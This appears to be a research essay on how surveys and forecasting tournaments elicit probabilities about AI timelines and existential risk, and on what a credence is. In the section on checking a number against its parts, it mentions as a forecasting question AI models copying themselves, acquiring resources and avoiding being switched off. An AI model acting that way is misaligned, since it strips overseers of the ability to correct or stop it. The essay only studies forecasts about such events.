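For someone with no belief, *w* is 1, so the first term of the formula disappears and the answer comes entirely from the form. With two categories the answer is 50%, which some survey respondents do write to mean that they have no idea. For most people *w* is probably between 0 and 1, and higher on subjects they know less about. That would fit Eyting and Schmidt's finding that preset ranges helped people who had little information.

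In principle, researchers can estimate *w* by asking people about the same possibilities divided in several different ways. A respondent whose answers track the same *p* across every partition has some credence, even if each answer is biased. The five-outcome question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI would suit this test, since an equal split would give the extremely bad outcome 20%.

### What a question gives away

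Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist who studies surveys, has argued that respondents treat response scales as a source of information. Someone who isn't sure how much television she watches may assume that the middle of the scale represents a typical viewer and place herself relative to it. Slovic and Monahan's participants could have reasoned similarly, taking a scale full of small probabilities as a sign that whoever wrote it expected small answers.

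Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie make a related argument about wording. Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because speakers don't choose between them at random. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. If people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" when it used to be full, then hearing "half empty" is evidence that it used to be full, and a listener who draws that inference is not making a mistake.

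Consider the question "By what year is it 50% likely?" It suggests that the event will come, and that the only uncertainty is when. A respondent who takes this as evidence should update by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × *P*(question asked this way, if the event will come) / *P*(question asked this way, if it won't).

Suppose a respondent starts with a 60% credence that the event will ever happen, which is odds of 1.5. She thinks people are twice as likely to ask "by what year" about an event that will happen as about one that won't. When she is asked that question, her odds double to 3, and her credence rises to 75%.

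This can have a large effect on the date. Suppose she thinks that, if the event happens at all, the chance that it happens within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/20). If *q* is her credence that it will ever happen, then her 50% date is the solution to

*q* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/20)) = 0.5.

| Credence that it will ever happen | Years until it is 50% likely |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 75% | 22 |
| 100% | 14 |

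The last row applies if she accepts what the question seems to assume instead of treating the question as evidence. These dates are invented, but they differ by about as much as the twofold gap between formats in the AI timeline surveys. Somebody who started with a credence of 40% would have no 50% date. The correct answer for her is "never", and being asked for a year doesn't encourage her to give it.

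Someone with a definite credence could respond this way, whether she learned something from the question or only went along with its assumption that the event will happen. Researchers could test whether this assumption causes the gap between formats by first asking whether the event will ever happen and then asking for a date. If the gap disappeared, the assumption would be a good explanation for it.

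The fixed-years format isn't neutral either, because asking about 10, 20 and 50 years suggests that those are sensible periods to consider. The unit may matter as well. Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, show that "34 more years" feels shorter than "until the age of 84" even when the two are the same length. They studied how long a period feels, so their result doesn't show that forecasts would change if people were asked for a year instead of a number of years, but it is a good reason to check.

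AI researchers presumably don't expect to learn much about AI from a survey. But a respondent who has never thought about when HLMI will arrive has few clues besides the survey itself about what answer would be reasonable.

### What people need to have in mind already

*Belief Assessment* divides constructing a subjective probability into forming a belief and judging how probable it is. The mechanisms above differ in how much of this a person has already done when the question is asked.

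Some explanations require a probability that already exists. The partition formula requires one whenever *w* is less than 1, though the person might have worked out *p* only a moment earlier. So does the Bounded Log-Odds model, which *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) describes as a successful account of distorted probabilities. The model converts a probability to log-odds, cuts off extreme values and combines the result with an anchor. If the anchor is 50%, which is zero in log-odds, and the original probability gets a weight of 0.7, then a probability of 1% moves from −4.6 in log-odds to −3.2, or about 4%. This could produce the compressed scale that people use for causes of death, but the process has to start from an existing probability, which in this example is the 1%.

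Naive sampling and support theory describe ways of constructing a probability. They require only that people recall some relevant examples or evidence, which they then count or weigh to produce the number. Information leakage can affect answers whether or not people already have a credence, because they can use a hint to revise an old estimate or form a new one.

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same gap between two groups, so we can't identify the mechanism from the size of a format effect. Lindskog and colleagues got further by comparing whole patterns of answers with the patterns each kind of memory would produce. If their model applies to death rates, Fischhoff and MacGregor's participants constructed their numbers while knowing a good deal about the subject. Someone who has never thought about the death rate for diabetes, for example, can still remember which people with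 diabetes died of it.

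## How stable and how accurate the same person's forecasts are

Laboratory studies show that people can know a subject well and still give different numbers in different formats. They don't show how stable one person's forecasts about AI are over months and years. In 2019, a team again asked the researchers who had taken the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI when HLMI would arrive.

### The same 49 researchers, three years later

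Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but a shift of that size could be due to chance with so few people.

Each person saw the same format both times, 27 of them fixed probabilities and 22 fixed years. These are the median answers:

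| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities:** years to a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| years to a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| years to a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Fixed years:** chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Every median in the fixed-years group fell by at least half, and the change was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The drops were between 0.7 and 1.0 in log-odds, about as large as the effect of format on HLMI answers in the 2023 survey. The fixed-probabilities group showed no detectable change (p = 0.86).

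The two groups may have changed equally, because a rough comparison of the two test statistics gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between the groups. The results therefore don't establish that one format picks up changes of mind and the other misses them. Running two tests also doubles the chance of a false alarm, and allowing for that raises the p-value of 0.03 to about 0.05.

Respondents also gave their raw answers as years from the date of each survey, so a researcher who repeated her 2016 answer in 2019 had moved her forecast three years later. If she still expected HLMI in 2063, her answer should have dropped from 47 years to 44. In calendar years, the fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance moved from 2063 to 2059, while its median for a 10% chance moved from 2033 to 2039.

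Nobody in the panel switched formats, so the data can't be used to test procedure invariance. A shift in the averages also doesn't show whether people kept their places in the ranking. The correlation between people's 2016 and 2019 answers would show that, but only roughly. With 22 people, a correlation of .5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .10 to .76, which would suggest that the answers are related but not how strongly.

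Testing whether people's forecasts are stable requires following individuals, because a steady group forecast can hide individual changes. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of researchers in 2019, whose combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. The new sample was asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The two dates could be this close even if most researchers had changed their minds, as long as some moved to earlier dates and others to later ones.

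The fresh sample allows one comparison of the same person's forecasts, between human-level AI and narrower milestones such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. Researchers who expected the milestones early were not detectably more likely to expect human-level AI early. That is surprising if each researcher has a general view of how fast AI is moving. But each person forecast only three milestones, and someone could reasonably expect an AI to write a bestseller soon and robots to do plumbing much later.

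### Months of paid argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people more reason to reconsider their forecasts than a second survey does. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Bonuses depended partly on how well people predicted other participants' answers, since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100.

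Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully sifting clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

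Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations for why people had not changed their forecasts. One often waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads suited complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If people barely engaged with each other's arguments, their failure to change their forecasts is weak evidence of how firm their beliefs were.

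The institute's 2023 project with sceptical and concerned participants, 11 of each, dealt with much of this. The two groups worked together for eight weeks, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these were their median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

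| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned group** | 25% | 20% |
| **Sceptical group** | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but only by about 8% in log-odds. Many participants said the arguments were not why they changed their forecasts.

These people probably weren't making up a new number each time. Someone improvising an estimate of extinction risk should change it more than this over eight weeks, especially with 11 intelligent people telling her she is wrong.

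But a steady answer might be a rehearsed public number rather than a stable credence. A person who has told friends and colleagues "25%" for years may keep saying it after it has stopped describing what she expects. The recruitment could have encouraged this, because someone invited to a project as a sceptic has a reason to stay sceptical. One tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had produced "tribal stubbornness" there too. For both groups in the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk. Participants may have been reasonably learning from well-informed people, or their forecasts may partly reflect the group's view rather than their own.

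### Checking a number against its parts

A rehearsed number and a credence should behave differently when someone asks about their consequences. Let *r* be a person's credence in an AI catastrophe and *E* some event that might happen first. If her beliefs are coherent, then

*r* = *P*(*E*) × *r*(if *E* happens) + [1 − *P*(*E*)] × *r*(if it doesn't).

The 2023 project asked for numbers of this kind. One event was an independent body concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and that they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the event happened. Cases where it happens therefore contribute 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, to the 0.1% total. The other 0.09% comes from cases where it doesn't happen, so the sceptics should lower their estimate to about 0.091%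 if 2030 passes without it.

These numbers are consistent with each other. If the sceptics had said that the event would raise their estimate to 20%, the event alone would have contributed 0.2%, twice their total estimate of 0.1%. So their total seems to have some connection to their other beliefs, though this test is easy to pass and the figures describe a group. Applying the formula to each participant's answers would be a better test.

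A more demanding version breaks the path to catastrophe into stages. The forecaster estimates the probability of each stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the results and compares the product with her direct estimate. But a mismatch is weak evidence that she has no credence, because small errors compound. Six stages at 80% each give 26%, while six at 70% give 12%, so a forecaster who could accept either figure for every stage could reach products that differ by more than a factor of two.

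A sceptic whose estimates for each stage multiply to 5%, but who still says 0.1%, may also have a reason to distrust the product. In the 2023 project, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting. She may believe that the list of stages is incomplete. She needs to say what is missing, but she isn't necessarily reporting two different credences.

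### An evening, or a paragraph

Other people change their estimates within an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

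The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

AI Impacts ran a similar test in writing. It asked people for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one short argument and asked again. The main poll had 500 respondents and is the subject of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Here is how people moved in the two studies:

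| | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvard event** | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| **Written arguments** | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The proportions who changed their answers are similar, but the Harvard audience mostly moved in one direction. Random changes should go up about as often as down. If all six of the downward moves at Harvard were noise, we would expect about six of the 29 upward moves to be noise as well, which leaves 23 people whom the event probably persuaded. By the same reasoning, only about 5% of the respondents in the AI Impacts poll moved up for a reason, and the other 30% who changed their answers may just have been inconsistent. (Some of them may have found the argument so weak that they sincerely lowered their estimate, so 30% is an upper limit.)

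Other details of the written test look more like instability than persuasion. Respondents rated the control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut her estimate from 26% to 0%. In a small first round, every argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average change became positive.

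The answer format mattered here too. People gave substantially lower initial probabilities when they chose from buttons, two of which covered the range below 5%, than when they used a slider or typed a number. Slider users also changed their answers more, in both directions. This may be because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place, in which case the extra changes would be noise in how people reported their beliefs and not in the beliefs themselves.

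An argument can also change people's answers by supplying a number. The argument least effective at raising estimates was that experts take extinction seriously, and it included 5% as an example of how likely they think it is. The median respondent started at 11%, so, as one reader suggested, some people may have moved towards the experts' figure. That would be a reasonable response to new information.

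### Learning or instability?

At Harvard, people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

We would expect this if newcomers construct their estimates and experts recall theirs. But newcomers with real credences would behave the same way, because a credence based on fewer considerations is easier to change. Before the event, estimates did not depend detectably on how much people knew, so a newcomer and an expert could both have said 50%. Suppose both had a real credence of 50%, the newcomer's based on one consideration for catastrophe and one against, and the expert's on 50 of each. If both then hear three new considerations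 for catastrophe and give them the same weight as the old ones, the newcomer moves to 4/5, or 80%, and the expert to 53/103, or just over 51%.

Social pressure could also produce the pattern, because the audience had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number. The speaker is also one of the two people who analysed the survey. Newcomers became more confident as well as more worried, but their confidence may not be a sign of learning, since the students who practised on easy choices between noises also expressed stronger preferences without becoming more consistent. Asking the audience again after a month would help to show whether they had learned something, because ratings that shift during a decision can return to their starting point within a week.

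In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in a large forecasting competition funded by the US intelligence community. Frequent updaters may simply have been more diligent, but their changes weren't all random.

Anyone who records her forecasts over time can be checked for too much movement. A person who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to move in any particular direction, because she would already have moved. If *p* is her credence now and *q* her credence later, the average of the possible values of *q* must equal *p*. It follows that

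average of (*q* − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*) − average of *q*(1 − *q*).

The left-hand side measures how much her forecast moves, and the right-hand side measures how much her uncertainty falls. The same equation holds for a series of updates if we add up the squared changes. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the total should average no more than 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, however much news arrives.

Now suppose she goes from 20% to 50% and back, twice. Each move adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.36, and she is no less uncertain than when she started. This could happen by chance on one question, since evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. If it happens across many questions, she is overreacting to news or her answers are unstable.

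By this standard, the tournament participants' steadiness isn't a fault if they received little relevant evidence. The answers in the 2023 project implied that even one of the best short-term questions, when it resolved in 2030, would on average close only about 5% of the gap between sceptical and concerned participants.

### Averaging one person's guesses

Instability has one useful consequence, which is that a person's second guess can improve on her first. Suppose each guess contains an error *b* that she makes every time and a fresh error that averages zero and has variance *s*². The average squared error is

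*b*² + *s*² for one guess, and *b*² + *s*²/2 for the mean of two.

If the error shared by a person's guesses and the error that varies independently from guess to guess are both typically 10 percentage points, averaging two guesses reduces the expected squared error from 200 to 150. Someone who recalls the same number each time makes the same error each time, so averaging doesn't help.

On the naive sampling model, people make new errors each time they guess, because they base each guess on a few examples from memory and may recall different ones next time. If the average is more accurate than the separate guesses, that would suggest the person knows more than she used on either occasion. Careless typing would also produce new errors, but a longer delay between guesses should help to distinguish the two explanations. After a few weeks she is less likely to remember her first guess and more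 likely to think of new examples, so the benefit of averaging should grow. It should not grow if the errors are only typing mistakes, since those are just as independent after five minutes as after a few weeks.

However many guesses she makes, averaging them never removes *b*. Other people's guesses can, if their persistent errors differ from hers.

### What rounding costs

If the exact numbers that forecasters give are arbitrary, rounding them should not make the forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), using 888,328 forecasts from the competition that Mellers and colleagues describe. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

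They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. They then divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin and scored it again. This is how much worse the score became on the median question:

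| | Original median score | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained individuals** | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| **Trained groups** | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The largest percentages overstate the loss of accuracy because superforecasters' scores were so low to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to seven bins changes the forecast to about 7% and makes the score roughly 13 times worse, but both are good forecasts.

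Still, the differences between the numbers clearly carry information. By a cautious statistical test, the average superforecaster could make use of 11.3 bins, or distinct ranges of probability. Education and numeracy did not predict how many bins a person could use, but an hour of training in probability did. Untrained individuals lost almost no accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into seven bins, so a difference between 61% and 64% in their forecasts probably means very little.

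When forecasters other than the superforecasters gave probabilities below about 14%, rounding those answers to 7% slightly improved the score on the median question. Their lowest probabilities were apparently too low, or at least too unreliable to be worth keeping. This is a reason to be wary of the public's answer of 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, although that answer came from a very different kind of question.

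The forecasts were short-term, made on average 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the longer and shorter questions in their data, but none of the questions ran for decades. The results show that many people can produce an informative number, perhaps by constructing it carefully, but they don't show that forecasters had a number in mind before reading the question.

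### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as we would expect if part of each person's error is not shared with the others.

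On AI, both groups were too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH** (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
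| **MMLU** (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| **QuALITY** (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Mathematical Olympiad gold** | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single surprise proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they aren't independent, since the same advances in AI contributed to all of them. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

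AI researchers have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would outplay professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that the 2016 forecasts implied AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and it had reached only two.

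Error and instability are different faults, and researchers need different evidence to detect them. In the formula for repeated guesses, *b* is the error a person would make again tomorrow, and *s* is her instability. Asking her again can reveal *s* but not *b*. If a superforecaster had said 2.3% for the Olympiad every day for a month, in both percentages and odds, her credence would have been stable but badly wrong. Scoring a forecast against the outcome measures the two kinds of error together. A forecaster who said 2% in the morning and 60% in the afternoon might have scored better on the Olympiad than the superforecaster, even though nobody could say what probability she believed.

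Learning from evidence can also make a forecast worse. If the 49 researchers moved their HLMI date to 2076 because progress between 2016 and 2019 had disappointed them, they updated as they should have. But after several years of rapid progress, the date in the 2023 survey was 2047, so the earlier move was probably in the wrong direction.

Forecasts of long-run risk can't be scored yet, and accuracy on short-run questions is a poor substitute. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

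## What a credence is, and whether instability shows there is none

Surveys and tournaments record the numbers people write down. Whether those numbers show that a person had a credence, or mismatched numbers show that she had none, depends on what a credence is. There are at least four accounts. On the first, people have a true credence, but their reports distort it. On the second, people construct a probability when they need one. On the third, the belief is real but no single number fits it. On the fourth, a credence is a pattern in what someone says and does, and that pattern may vary with what she has in mind.

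### A true credence behind distorted reports

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares a person who states probabilities to a surveyor. When a surveyor measures the sides and angles of a field, small errors mean that the figures never quite fit together. She still assumes that the field has a shape, and uses geometry to find the distances that best fit her measurements. The laws of probability can be used in the same way to find the beliefs that best fit a person's stated probabilities.

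Their model has three parts: an event, the person's true probability π for it, and the number *q* that she states. The true probabilities obey the laws of probability, while the stated ones need not. An investigator, who may be the same person in a more reflective mood, works back from *q* to π with Bayes' rule:

*P*(π given *q*) is proportional to *P*(*q* given π) × *P*(π).

The first factor on the right describes how well the person reports what she believes, and the second is what the investigator expected her to believe.

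In one of their examples, someone gives an event a 0.6 probability of happening and a 0.3 probability of not happening, though the two should add up to 1. A 0.3 chance of not happening implies a 0.7 chance of happening, so she has reported the same credence twice, as 0.6 and as 0.7. In log-odds, those are 0.41 and 0.85. If both reports are unbiased, equally noisy and independent, and the investigator had no strong expectations, the best estimate is the average of the log-odds, 0.63, which is a probability of 0.65. This average has half the variance of either report.

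The gain can be larger if the person also estimates the probability indirectly. Suppose she puts the chance of an energy crisis in the next decade at 0.7. She also thinks it is 0.5 if new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and that the technology has an even chance of arriving. Those answers imply 0.65. Reconciling this with her direct answer gives 0.67, which under ideal conditions is three times as precise as the direct answer, where precision means one divided by the variance. But if the errors in her answers have a correlation of 0.5, because she has the same considerations in mind each time, it is only one and a half times as precise.

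The method gives sensible results for the typical format effect in AI timelines. If a researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years on one form and 30% on another, the method would give 40%. It does much worse with someone who says 2% and then 1 in 30 million, because the result depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000, while averaging the raw probabilities gives 1%, almost 400 times as much. In the energy example, the choice of scale made no difference to two decimal places.

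Nor does the reconciled figure pin anything down. For two unbiased reports to differ by 13.3 units of log-odds without very bad luck (more than two standard errors), each needs a typical error of about 4.7 units. Their average then has an error of 3.3, and two of those on either side of 1 in 38,000 take us from 1 in 30 million to 2%. Those are the two answers we started with. (The algebra guarantees this for any pair of numbers.)

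The simple version also assumes that neither report is biased, which the AI surveys give good reason to doubt. Lindley and colleagues mention that a more general version could allow for bias, but the investigator would have to know the bias of each format, and nobody does yet.

They don't worry much about whether π exists. They assume that people have coherent probabilities "in some sense", and present this as a compromise between assuming that people are coherent and denying it. They consider the objection that if people are incoherent, it is odd to assume a coherent investigator. They answer that one has to assume coherence somewhere or the process never ends, and that a fallible person with pencil and paper can often find and fix her own inconsistencies.

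That is plausible, but what a person would conclude with pencil and paper isn't necessarily what she thought beforehand. Lindley and colleagues expect the extra question to help when each estimate "conveys some valid information that is not included in the others". In the energy example, if thinking about solar power brought in something she had left out, then 0.67 may be a new opinion rather than one she already held. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a successful reconciliation can't show that there was a true credence to recover.

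If a respondent had a credence, the argument from mismatched answers fails at its first premise, because someone can hold a credence and still report it inaccurately.

### Probabilities that people make

Tversky also helped to develop the opposite view. Glenn Shafer, who devised the theory of belief functions, an alternative to Bayesian probability, worked out his constructive view in discussions with him. In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer (1981) complains that some Bayesians seem to think we have numerical probabilities for everything "hidden in our psyche". He thinks people may start with vague beliefs, but that these aren't numerically precise and usually have no very definite structure. He also thinks it would be silly to argue about which theory of probability such beliefs obey. In *Weighing Evidence*, Shafer and Tversky (1983) also deny that people arrive with well-structured beliefs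 "waiting to be 'elicited'".

On this view, somebody who says 30% is making a comparison, not reporting a number she found by introspection. She judges that her evidence supports the claim about as strongly as it would if she knew that a chance device with a 30% chance of coming up "yes" would settle the matter. She need not think that AI catastrophe is anything like a chance device. In a talk decades later, Shafer (2016) still described probability judgment as argument by analogy.

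What a person's number means depends on what she compares her evidence with. In Shafer's own theory, she compares it with messages that may or may not be reliable. Suppose her only evidence about AI catastrophe is one argument that it will happen, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is sound. If it is sound, catastrophe follows. If it isn't, she has learned nothing either way. Her degree of belief in catastrophe is then 0.3, her degree of belief in no catastrophe is zero, and the other 0.7 is uncommitted. A Bayesian who says 30% assigns the other 70% to no catastrophe, but a survey would record the same answer from both.

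Shafer and Tversky thought constructed probabilities could still be useful, because people can construct them well or badly. In *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (1985), they ask how many eggs the United States produces in a day. You could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays, or you could guess the number of people and how many eggs each one eats, then add some for waste and exports. The second method is much better because most of us have no idea how many chickens there are, although nobody starts with the answer in mind under either method.

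One of their examples of a probability is a swimming race. Curt Langley is leading after 1,000 of 1,650 yards, going much faster than the spectators have ever seen him swim. Will he win? They suggest considering whether he will keep up the pace, slow down or collapse, and how likely he is to win in each case. Here is how that might go, with invented numbers:

| | Chance of this happening | Chance that he then wins |
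|---|---|---|
| **Keeps up the pace** | 80% | 95% |
| **Slows down** | 15% | 50% |
| **Collapses** | 5% | 50% |

The total is 0.76 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.86, or 86%. The spectator didn't have this figure in her head before she worked it out. But the figure isn't arbitrary, because another spectator can dispute the 80% by pointing out that Curt was much slower a few weeks earlier. Shafer and Tversky say that the result of such an exercise is an argument, open to criticism and counter-argument.

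This approach also helps with an old puzzle about people who start with no probability. Bayes' rule turns an earlier probability into a later one, so it seems to need a number to begin with. *Dissonance and Consistency According to Shackle and Shafer* (1981) recalls that the statistician R. A. Fisher contradicted Bayesian principles by trying to get a precise final probability without a precise initial one. The spectator avoids this problem because she judges each number in the table from everything she knows at once. She needs an initial probability only if she sets some evidence aside and updates on it later.

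The weakness of this approach is that a good argument can still lead to a wrong number, and Shafer and Tversky concede that checking probabilities against outcomes is often difficult. They compare analyses by how insightful and convincing each one is. This leaves open which format to use for AI estimates. Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed year and asking for the year by which it reaches a fixed probability are two designs, and we have to ask which one uses questions respondents can answer. The list of rare events that Karger's team showed the public also changed the design, and may have made it better or worse.

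On this account the argument's conclusion is true, at least for most people and most questions about AI. But Shafer and Tversky reached it by considering what weighing evidence involves, not from mismatched answers, so it would hold just as well for someone whose answers always matched.

### A belief without a single number

Philosophers distinguish an imprecisely measured credence from an indeterminate one. An imprecisely measured credence has a definite value, just as a person has a definite weight even when their bathroom scales round to the nearest kilogram. An indeterminate credence is more like the area of a mountain, which no instrument can find exactly because there is no exact boundary between the mountain and the valley. More and better questions should keep narrowing the range of estimates if the credence is definite, but the narrowing should stop while the range is still wide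 if it is indeterminate.

Knowing how beliefs get numbers helps explain how a belief could lack one. Lindley and colleagues again compare this to physical measurement. We can order objects by weight with a balance, and if one object outweighs another, its side stays heavier when we add the same third object to both sides. That rule is a large part of what makes numerical weights possible. The corresponding rule for beliefs is that if you think A is more likely than B, you should think "A or C" is more likely than "B or C", as long as C can't happen together with either A or B.

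Numbers then summarise a person's comparisons, and they are unique only if she makes enough comparisons. Suppose a woman is sure that extinction from AI is less likely than drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 50, and more likely than drawing it from a bag of 30 million. She has no opinion about where it falls between those. Any probability between 1 in 30 million and 1 in 50 fits her beliefs, so a researcher who picked one would be adding something to her view.

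There is a simple way to check whether she is in this state. Ask her to compare extinction from AI with a bag of 1,000 balls. If she can't say which is likelier, perhaps she finds them equally likely. So take away half the balls, leaving the marked one in, which doubles the chance of drawing it. A person who had been exactly balanced would now choose the bag. If she still can't say, the two weren't equal for her. (She might have an exact credence that she can't get at, so the check isn't conclusive.)

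Does a range that wide say anything? It does exclude some answers. Someone whose credence runs from 1 in 30 million to 2% disagrees with the typical AI researcher, who says 5%. But she will find it very hard to learn from evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at both ends of her range by the same factor, as long as she has a definite view of how strong the evidence is. Her range therefore stays 13.3 units wide in log-odds whatever happens. Here is what it looks like after several pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of extinction:

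| Pieces of evidence | Bottom of the range | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
| 5 | 1 in 940,000 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 | 95% |
| 25 | 53% | over 99.999% |

She began by thinking that extinction was unlikely. After ten warnings, she can't say whether it is nearly certain or has a 1 in 29,000 chance. Few respondents would say this describes them.

The account works better if it treats the belief as a set of complete probability assignments and not just a range for each event. Suppose the woman's range for extinction from any cause runs from 1 in 15 million to 5%. Two separate ranges would allow her to give AI 2% and all causes together 1 in 15 million, which is impossible. In a set of complete assignments, each one can make the risk from AI smaller than the total. Shafer shows that two such sets can agree on the lowest probability of every event and still disagree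 once the person learns something new. So she can have a very wide range for an event and still make quite definite comparisons between events, and those comparisons may contain most of what she believes.

Researchers could test this account by asking people for ranges, as Lindley and colleagues did when they had one person give a range for each of his probabilities of dying from various causes. If an indeterminate belief explains the public's two answers about AI, the ranges people give on the first form should include their second answer. The account can't explain someone who says "2%, or anyway between 1% and 5%" on the first form and then writes 1 in 30 million on the second.

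Where the account does fit, both answers are faithful reports, so the argument's first premise is false again. Someone who insists that a credence is a single number could accept the conclusion, but would then learn little from it about whether the respondent had a belief.

### Credence as a pattern

The accounts so far treat a credence as something in the mind that a report may or may not match. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes another approach, in which having a degree of belief partly consists in a disposition to make certain choices. In the simplest version, your credence in rain is 0.3 if you would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. This assumes that you care only about the money.

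Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that offering someone a bet can change the belief the bet is supposed to measure. Whether you would take the bet depends on what you would believe after the offer, not on what you believe now. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 52 chance that the next card a stranger in a bar turns over will be the queen of hearts. He then offers you even money that it won't be. You start to wonder what he has done to the deck, and you no longer think the chance is 1 in 52.

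Shafer and Tversky object, more fundamentally, that a gambler bets on a team because he believes it will win, and doesn't usually work out what he believes by looking at his bets. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition in terms of bets or preferences succeeds. They treat degree of belief as a basic concept whose meaning comes from its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision.

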